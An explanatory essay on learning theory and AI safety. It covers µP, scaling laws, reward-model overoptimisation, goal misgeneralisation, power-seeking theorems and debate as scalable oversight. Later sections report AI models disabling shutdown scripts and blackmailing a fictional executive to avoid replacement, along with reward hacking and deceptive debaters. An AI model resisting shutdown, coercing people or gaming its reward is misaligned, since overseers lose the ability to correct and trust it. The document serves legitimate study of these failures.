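The solution came from studying networks of infinite width. Theorists write each setting as a constant multiplied by a power of the width, and look for the powers that keep training stable without freezing the features. For the simple network, the v weights should start at about 1/n and have a learning rate of η/n, while the u weights should have a learning rate of ηn. One step then adds ηgu/n to each v weight, which changes the output by about ηgx at any width. The u weights also change by about ηg, so the hidden layer learns too.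 Simon and colleagues explain that if training neither blows up nor has no effect, the choice of powers leads to one of two limits, one with frozen features and one with changing features. Only the second lets the hidden layer learn, so there is little doubt about which powers an engineer should use.

This set of powers is the Maximal Update Parametrization, or µP. It removes most of the effect of width on the size of a training step, so the best value of the constant η settles down as networks get wider. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, turned this into a procedure:

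1. Set up the large model according to µP.
2. Build a small version of it and try many hyperparameters on that.
3. Copy the best ones to the large model without further tuning.

In one experiment with a network that classified small images, the best learning rate under the usual settings shifted by a factor of about ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192, and the narrow network's best value trained the wide one very poorly, if at all. With µP, the best learning rate at width 128 was still the best at 8,192.

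They then tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion, almost 170 times larger. The larger model beat the published scores of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as the main training run. Trying ten settings on the full-sized model would have taken ten full training runs. For BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters, they tuned a model with 13 million, which took about as much computation in total as training BERT-large once.

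Yang and colleagues found that the method does not carry over settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, and that it may not be enough when developers train a model further on a small dataset. The engineering has again gone somewhat further than the theory behind it. For depth, batch size and length of training, Yang and colleagues had experiments but no theoretical justification. The theory describes networks of unlimited width, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

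### What the forecasts leave out

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a developer can't tell from a lower loss which abilities have improved. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 text collections in Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison. It also scored higher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it scored lower in four, including college mathematics (32% against Gopher's 37%) and moral scenarios (36.5% against 40.2%). Some of the lower scores may be due to chance, because subjects such as college mathematics have only about a hundred questions.

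OpenAI ran into the same difficulty with GPT-4. It successfully predicted how often the model would solve a selected set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But on a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed that trend. OpenAI concluded in its report that some abilities remain hard to predict.

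Safety-related behaviour is just as uneven. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 pieces of text with Chinchilla and scored them for insults, threats and other toxic language. The average score was 0.087, a negligible difference from Gopher's 0.081. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% against Gopher's 29.5%. Chinchilla's lower loss came with more truthful answers but no less toxicity, and nobody could have predicted either result from the formula.

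Rare behaviour barely affects the average loss. Suppose a dangerous answer depends on one token in a million, and a larger model makes those tokens about 150 times more probable. Its loss on them falls by 5, but its average loss falls by only 0.000005. The original and refitted constants give predictions for Gopher's loss that differ by more than a thousand times that amount.

A model's motives are even harder to predict. Two models that assign the same probabilities to the training text have the same loss, even if they would act very differently in situations the text does not cover. These scaling laws also describe only the first stage of training, and later training on human judgements changes how a model treats users and which requests it refuses.

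The exponents are also measurements. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that existing mathematics suggests an exponent of about 0.5 for the size penalty, at least in two-layer networks, and at most 0.5 for the data penalty. They measured 0.34 and 0.28. Halving the data penalty would take four times as much text with an exponent of 0.5, but twelve times as much with 0.28. Theorists have tried to explain the measured values by the geometry of the data, by the frequency of different skills in it, or by the way networks pack many concepts into few neurons. According to Simon and colleagues, none of these explanations can reliably predict the exponents for realistic systems, although recent work has made some progress. Until one can, nobody knows under what conditions the curves would stop holding. The Kaplan formula shows the risk, since it fitted its own data well and still led several companies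 to train models that were too large for their budgets.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues believe that such gaps will close. Their April 2026 paper proposes the name "learning mechanics" for a theory that would describe training the way physics describes motion. It would predict averages, not individual parameters, just as the gas laws describe pressure without tracking each molecule. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

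Mathematicians can work out exactly how some simplified networks learn. A network with no nonlinear steps, for example, learns stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones. Realistic networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

The equations for a neural network often become simpler as its size goes to infinity. The analysis behind µP is the most useful example so far.

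Scaling laws are the best-known empirical laws. Another concerns the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply its slope changes as the parameters move. If the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate (20 for a learning rate of 0.1), gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss overshoots by more at each step. When researchers train real networks using all the data at every step, the curvature typically rises to about this threshold and stays there, and training continues. Theorists can now explain why the curvature levels off, but they can't fully explain why it rises.

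Researchers can increasingly separate the effects of hyperparameters that engineers used to tune together by trial and error. µP helps them do this, as do rules for adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes.

Different networks often learn similar solutions, a pattern called universality. Two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Language models and image models also seem to develop more similar internal representations as they improve, though the result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

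These five vary in strength. µP gives engineers a number they can use, and a scaling law gives them a forecast they can test. Universality is mainly evidence that there may be something simple to explain. Solvable cases give exact answers, but for networks that nobody would deploy.

The claim about safety is mostly a hope. Simon and colleagues argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the quantities that matter. They also expect a theory to support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by identifying its internal computations. Researchers in that field often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity and that only a few concepts are active at a time. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. For both arguments,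 Simon and colleagues give no example of a system that learning mechanics has already made safer.

Some critics object that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent and that researchers now have far more to measure. Other critics say the theory deals with networks much simpler than a language model, and Simon and colleagues answer that partial theories such as µP are already useful. They accept that studying behaviour and internal mechanisms will remain necessary, and that any complete account also needs a theory of data. Some people expect AI systems to work out the theory themselves. Simon and colleagues think human experts will stay involved for some time, and add that people who want to supervise AI should have a theory they can understand. This last reply is the weakest, because if AI systems do produce the theory faster, people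 could still learn it from them. The need for supervision is therefore more a reason for people to understand the theory than to discover it.

*Quick Paper Review* is an online response to the paper by a sympathetic but unconvinced reviewer, who finds the practical applications weak for such a confident title and argues that the research has mostly explained things people already knew. Deep learning engineers told the reviewer that academic theory of this sort had not been useful for language models. The reviewer treats µP as the main exception, but thinks someone could have found its rules by experiment or with a very simple model like the small network above.

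When Imbue, the company where Simon works, announced the paper by Simon and colleagues, it claimed that developers now use µP to train production-scale language models. Imbue has an interest in saying so, and the reviewer relies on private conversations, so neither account is strong evidence of what frontier companies do. The two accounts are compatible if developers use µP but little else.

In the discussion below the review, one commenter suggested that sophisticated theory's failure to connect with frontier models is informative, because it implies that the explanation lies in the data. The reviewer was not persuaded, because experiments in 2016 had shown that networks can memorise completely random labels, so it was already clear that a theory of why they do well on new examples had to take the data into account. The reviewer also found it unclear why a theory of data should do better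 if theories of learning have been of little use.

The reviewer's most important point for safety is that learning mechanics is not meant to reveal what a particular network has learned. Even a complete version of the theory would therefore not let an auditor check one model for a hidden flaw.

### Stronger models and safer ones

So far, predictive theory has clearly helped developers build stronger models, but it is much less clear that it has helped them build safer ones. Developers have used scaling laws to get better models from the same amount of computation, and µP to find good training settings with less computation. Simon and colleagues list better performance for a given amount of computation among the practical aims of their programme. Similarly, Carnot's theory did more for the efficiency of steam engines than for their safety.

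The same theory can plausibly help safety. A company that can forecast a model's loss before training has time to prepare tests and security, and a regulator could ask for the forecast. But this benefit depends on also predicting dangerous abilities from the loss, which is much less reliable than predicting the loss itself. A company can use the theory to train a better model without making that second prediction. This does not show that work on theory makes the world less safe, since developers would have kept building larger models by trial and error without it. Still, a theorist who wants to improve safety cannot assume that every advance in understanding will do so.

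A more direct approach is to fit scaling laws to safety quantities. Researchers have done this for the damage caused by optimising too hard against a reward model and for the frequency of rare failures. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, did it for the supervision of strong models by weaker ones. They gave models ratings like those of chess players, both for general ability and for skill in four games in which one side tries to deceive the other, which tries to detect the deception. Supervision became less likely to succeed as the gap in general ability grew. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess means that the stronger player should score about 91%, they estimated that supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game and only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three.

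These estimates come from games with clear rules and a known winner, and supervising a real system involves neither. But they express a safety problem as a curve that later experiments can contradict. They also suggest that a developer would need to know how much more capable its new model is than the models and people checking it, and a forecast of the loss does not provide that.

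## Predicting how training goes wrong

People knew that optimising for an imperfect measure could go wrong long before anyone quantified the damage. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually put it, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

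A reward model is this sort of measure because it imitates people's judgements imperfectly. Training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, including those that the reward model overrates. In 2016, OpenAI described a simple case from a boat-racing video game, where the reward was the game's score. The trained agent got a high score by going in circles and hitting the same targets, without finishing the race.

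### How far a reward model can be pushed

Such stories show that the problem exists, but a developer needs to know how much optimisation is too much. Measuring that with people is expensive because each measurement takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of those comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

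They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To put both on one scale, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(new probability / old probability), over the new model's answers

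If the new model makes each of its answers 100 times as probable as the old one did, KL is ln 100, or 4.6. For best-of-n selection there is an exact formula, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues used the square root of KL as their distance, d, and found that the average gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The a term is the early gain, and the b term is the damage that eventually exceeds it.

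Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b). The reinforcement learning curve has slope a − b ln d − b, so it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) with a height of b times that distance.

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n selection. The gold scores are in standard deviations.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
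|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises with each row of this table, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop at 147.

For reinforcement learning, if a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.01 when d = 4.06. Gao and colleagues found that a larger proxy has a smaller b and almost the same a. If b falls to 0.20, the gain peaks at 1.48 when d = 7.39. A fairly small improvement in the reward model therefore allows much more optimisation, because b is in an exponent in the formula for the peak.

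One example of the decline uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model also gave it a high score. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado, which it gave almost four times the sponge's score. The gold model scored that answer well below average. The trend is not smooth for a single question, though. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Most people would probably disagree with that score, as the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement.

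Gao and colleagues explain the curve with two kinds of error. If the proxy is just the true score plus random noise, selecting the highest-scoring answers also favors those that scored well by luck. When the true score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, half of any apparent gain is luck and half is real, so noise alone cannot make the true score fall. The fall probably comes from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

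The best-of-n formula was partly a prediction. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it held. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, but it cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

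### What later work has changed

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's comparisons, most often with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), but this does not avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the limit on movement was loose, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of the training data. The logarithmic formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The rise and fall seems to be general, but the exact formula is less certain.

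Gao and colleagues had also found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one before testing it. They treat the true quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve. The best of m such draws is typically about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average, and a developer cannot pick out good answers that no comparison has covered. This leads to a ceiling:

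gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. With p at 10%, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.3σ, and a million allow up to 4.9σ, so a thousand times as much feedback raises the maximum gain by only about half. The formula also gives a stopping rule, because moving beyond K ≈ ln(pM) adds risk without further benefit.

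In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while the square root of M explained only 80.3%. Plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and its fit was clearly different from that of the square root of ln M only for the larger proxies. They have not yet tested the rule with human judges or on a model that training changes.

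Engineers usually respond by subtracting a penalty for KL from the reward during training. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup the penalty gave no benefit beyond that of stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the original model writes a certain junk answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000 when ordinary answers score about zero. A new model that writes the junk once in a thousand times gains 10 points of average reward. Its KL is only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. So the penalty barely increases, even though the other 999 answers are no better than before.

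Kwa and colleagues then examined two real reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails, where this does not happen. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. Real errors are probably not independent, but the proof matters for Goodhart's law because whether a measure fails when optimised hard depends on the kind of errors it makes, and an engineer can sometimes change those. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in taking the over-optimisation curves it finds in RLHF, DPO and best-of-n selection as proof of the law. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) suggests that changing the penalty may help with bad errors. With heavy-tailed proxies,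 true quality rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but it was steadier when the penalty used a different measure of distance.

None of these experiments involved serious harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most known cases of reward hacking are benign, but proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount gives good results. Results therefore rise and then fall, as in the experiments, but the fall is much deeper. So far, this deeper fall has been shown only mathematically.

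### When the goal only fits the training levels

Even a perfect reward might not be enough. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argued that a system could get full marks throughout training and still come out with the wrong goal. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training searches for parameters that score well, without regard to how the resulting network works inside.
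2. On hard tasks, a network that searches through possible plans for ones that serve some goal may score well. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser.
3. Training tests the network only in training situations, so it cannot separate two goals that recommend the same actions there.
4. In a new situation the two goals may conflict, and the network will then pursue its own goal with all its skill.

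"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training is red. Going to doors and going to red things therefore earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent could go to either. The paper also uses evolution as an analogy, but cautions against relying on it too heavily. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it produced people who want other things and sometimes choose to have no children.

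Hubinger and colleagues admitted that the conditions under which training produces a mesa-optimiser were very poorly understood. They gave no probabilities, and in 2019 nobody had a clear example of one in a trained network.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level, gets past monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall, but the levels otherwise varied enough that the agent could not memorise a route. In testing, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the monsters skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

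An agent that runs to the right will sometimes get the coin by accident, so the experiment needs a baseline. In another version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin in 56% of levels and the normally trained agent got it in 59%, perhaps only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The other environments varied the theme:

- A mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
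- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose in testing between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had settled whether the goal was the colour or the shape.
- An agent that earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect keys that it had no use for.

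Langosco and colleagues tested whether these agents were pursuing a goal or had simply failed. They compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal and if it were following a fixed routine. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for an agent that went straight to where the goal used to be, and 7% for one that had memorised its route and got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for anything much larger, so the claim that agents in CoinRun have a goal is based on how their behaviour looks.

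Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. This is encouraging for engineers, but the experimenters knew which coincidence to break because they had created it. Language model developers don't have a list of everything that happened to go along with good behaviour in the training data.

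The experiments confirm step 4 of the argument more than step 2. The agents stayed capable while their apparent goal went wrong. But Langosco and colleagues state that they did not show mesa-optimisation, and an agent can run to the right without searching through plans. That weakens the original argument as an account of how networks work. If anything, it makes the problem look more common, since the problem no longer depends on the network having an unusual structure.

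### Why many goals might favour power

The agent that hoarded keys had come to treat a means as an end. Instrumental convergence, the argument that Bostrom set out in 2014, concerns systems that pursue means only because they serve a goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had already made the case in 2008 in *The Basic AI Drives*. He imagined a robot whose only goal was to win at chess. It would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while off. It would also try to get more computing power and to stop anyone from changing its goal. Omohundro expected such tendencies in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

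In 2021 Alexander Turner, Andrew Critch and three colleagues turned part of this into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a small example of the main idea, an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes are given random rewards from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is the best choice in three cases out of four.

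The proof starts with any set of rewards that makes switching off best. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for any one of the other three outcomes makes staying on best, so each set that favours switching off corresponds to three that favour staying on. The full theorem extends this to larger worlds, where it shows that for most reward functions the best course keeps more options open.

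The assumptions do a lot of the work:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see all of it.
- The agent acts optimally, which no trained network does.
- For the long-run results, the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.
- "Most" treats all ways of shuffling the rewards alike.

The last assumption is the easiest to dispute, because developers do not choose rewards at random, and an agent that gets its highest reward for switching off when asked will switch off. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition. Turner has since warned against using results about optimal behaviour as evidence about trained networks. The theorem makes the argument precise, but it does not show whether training produces anything like the agents it describes.

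### Shutdown and blackmail in the laboratory

By 2025 language models could use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, so researchers could test the argument on them. Palisade Research, a non-profit in California, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the machine down. Some models rewrote or disabled the script and carried on. The fuller report, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The rate of interference depended mostly on the model and the wording of the prompt. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some models interfered in up to 97% of trials.

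Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in a scenario where the model had access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. None of the models resorted to blackmail when Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goals and the company's.

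These results look like Omohundro's chess robot, but critics have objected to the method. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the shutdown test in 2025. They pointed out that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When they added a sentence giving the shutdown priority, the models they tested complied. They interpreted the earlier resistance as confusion about what the user wanted, not an attempt to survive. In Palisade's later trials, clearer wording reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in every model.

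Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI raised a wider objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and described the animals in human terms. They asked for proper control conditions and hypotheses that a result could contradict. Anthropic conceded some of the problem in its own report. Its scenario left the model few other options and placed the compromising email where the model could hardly miss it, and a model trained on many thrillers may simply continue the plot.

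Part of the first objection is mistaken. Omohundro's argument requires only a task that shutdown would interrupt, such as a set of unfinished maths problems, and not a wish to survive. But he expected resistance unless designers took special care to prevent it, and if one sentence is enough for many models, sometimes very little care is needed. The objection from fiction is harder to answer, because a model copying a story would write the same email as a model reasoning about means and ends. The difference matters for the remedy, since better training data could stop the copying but would do less about the reasoning. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring the behaviour out. The control condition in the blackmail study does support the conclusion that threats and conflicting goals caused the behaviour in that setting.

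### The record of the early predictions

Supporters of these arguments often say that events have proved them right. How much credit they deserve depends on what they predicted before the evidence came in.

| Argument | Stated before the test | Fitted or discovered afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over-optimisation | The best-of-n curve from n = 1,000 to 60,000 | The curve for reinforcement learning and all the constants |
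| Wrong goal from training | That skill can survive while the goal changes, and the designs of the cheese and key tests | Which coincidence the agent latches on to, and how little variety corrects it |
| Power as a means | That a system will avoid shutdown to finish its task | Which models do it, how often, and how much the wording matters |

The conceptual arguments helped researchers identify what to look for reasonably well. Other researchers had proposed the cheese and key tests in 2019 and 2020, before anyone ran them. But the arguments did not predict how often such failures would occur, so it is difficult to say what result would have counted against them. If the CoinRun agent had gone for the coin, a supporter could have said that the game was too simple.

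Informal lists of successes have this weakness too. In late 2024, freedomandutility asked an effective altruism forum for examples in the post *What predictions from theoretical AI Safety research have been confirmed*. Commenters' examples included the predictions that people would choose to let AI systems out of confinement, that intelligent systems would not automatically be moral, and that a system could become aware of its own situation without any special breakthrough. The commenter who offered the last recalled arguing about it with machine learning researchers between 2020 and 2022, so there was a real rival view. It is less clear that anyone who understood the systems disagreed with the others. Asked for evidence that AI minds are strange, one commenter cited conversations with models not yet trained on human feedback. But on almost any theory, a model trained to imitate all kinds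 of text should produce strange and immoral text. Nobody in the thread listed failed predictions, so it cannot give a success rate.

One prediction that critics dispute concerns how advanced AI would arrive. In a long debate in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued that a single project might pull far ahead of the world through a few insights, while the economist Robin Hanson expected many developers to advance together. Several companies have since produced frontier models at about the same time, by spending enormous sums on computers. In reply, Yudkowsky has cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that was given only the rules of Go and surpassed the best human players within days. But Go is a narrow game, and on general abilities the record so far looks more like Hanson's forecast.

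The more important dispute is about human values. Early writers on AI safety pointed out that it is hard to write down what people want. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a smile. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this problem had turned out to be much smaller than expected. When someone describes a plan to GPT-4 and asks whether people would find it acceptable, its answer is usually about as sensible as a person's, even though nobody had to write the rules down.

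Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had never doubted that a very intelligent machine would understand people, and that the hard part was making it act on that understanding. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had titled a 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Barnett had anticipated this reply. He accepted that Yudkowsky and the others expected a superintelligence to understand human values. He claimed that they had thought people would find it difficult to get a usable statement of those values before such a machine existed, and that a language model's judgements now come close to being one.

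Both sides can find support in the older texts, which were not written to be scored. Experiments on reward models help with what remains of the disagreement. A reward model is a usable statement of human preferences, learned from examples, as Barnett describes, and it judges ordinary answers well. Gao and colleagues showed that it becomes unreliable when another system searches hard for answers that it scores highly, and that larger reward models stay reliable under more optimisation. So the early writers seem to have been too pessimistic about teaching a machine to recognise what people want, but right that the result would be a poor target for unlimited optimisation. The same kind of experiment could measure how hard one can safely optimise against a judge as good as a current frontier model, provided someone can find a better judge to serve as the gold standard.

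## Designing a supervision method from theory and testing it: the case of debate

Gao and colleagues had a better judge to check their reward models against, but developers of the most capable models may not have one. People already struggle to check a long proof or a large change to a program, and they would struggle more if its author knew far more than they did. Scalable oversight is the problem of how a weaker supervisor can keep training a stronger system correctly. Debate, one proposed solution, started as a theoretical argument in 2018, and theorists have since changed its rules twice because of a problem found in trials with people.

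### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how people can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, for a system to copy. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot, but they can judge the system's attempts, as in RLHF. On the hardest tasks, people cannot even judge the answer, because it may have a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

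Debate is a proposal to train AI systems to find the flaws in each other's answers. Two systems, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. After training, developers need only the opening answer.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of passports. The debate follows a single line of argument and ignores the beaches and the weather. But if both debaters are good, Alice would have avoided any answer that Bob could defeat, so the argument they do have is evidence about how the other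 arguments would have gone. Similarly, an amateur can get a fair idea of which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game, without understanding the moves.

Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues' central claim was that it is, and they said that researchers would have to test this by experiment in each setting.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

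One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. The rules require her to split her claim in half, so she says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second half, and Alice says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges 13 to 16, and Alice says there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob challenges 15 to 16, and Alice has to name the prime, so she says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

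The judge only had to add small numbers and check one of them. With a trillion numbers, 40 halvings would be enough. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

A judge working alone can generally settle questions that are quick to work out. An adviser who supplies an answer lets the judge settle questions that are hard to work out but quick to check, like a sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle much harder questions, such as who wins a complicated board game from a given position.

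To make this exact, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. H is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q.

| Who helps the judge | The answer is yes if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One adviser | some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
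| Two debaters, one statement each | some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters, polynomially many turns | some x₀, for every x₁, some x₂, and so on, gives H = 1 | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They proved that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew how to rewrite any such question in the form shown in the last row. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

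The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misjudges the final step. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and listed reasons it might not apply to people, including their tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe.

### A test with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Both players saw the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only four or six pixels. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not fake. In a game that OpenAI published, the dishonest player revealed the curve at the bottom of a 5 to make it look like a 6, but the judge still chose 5.

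| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the honest player got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies about it. Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to a claim in advance, so that it could not change its claim to fit the pixels already shown. According to the theory, this commitment helps because it reduces the number of arguments that the debate must cover.

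The players were search programs with full access to the judge, and they tried thousands of continuations before each move. The experiment therefore tested something close to the optimal play that the theorem assumes, but it did not show that training would produce such play. A six-pixel game is also too short for a long argument.

### What went wrong with human debaters

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on trials with people as both debaters and judges. The questions were physics problems too hard for the judges, and one debater had to defend a wrong answer. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules in response:

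- They avoided precise answers and steered away from their weak points. The new rules made each debater state a set of claims, one of which became the subject of the next round.
- They made claims that were all true but gave a false impression. The honest debater could now challenge whether the claims supported the answer.
- They used a vague term and later chose whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater that had not seen the later rounds. People cannot be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds answered instead.

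None of the changes stopped a dishonest debater from building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

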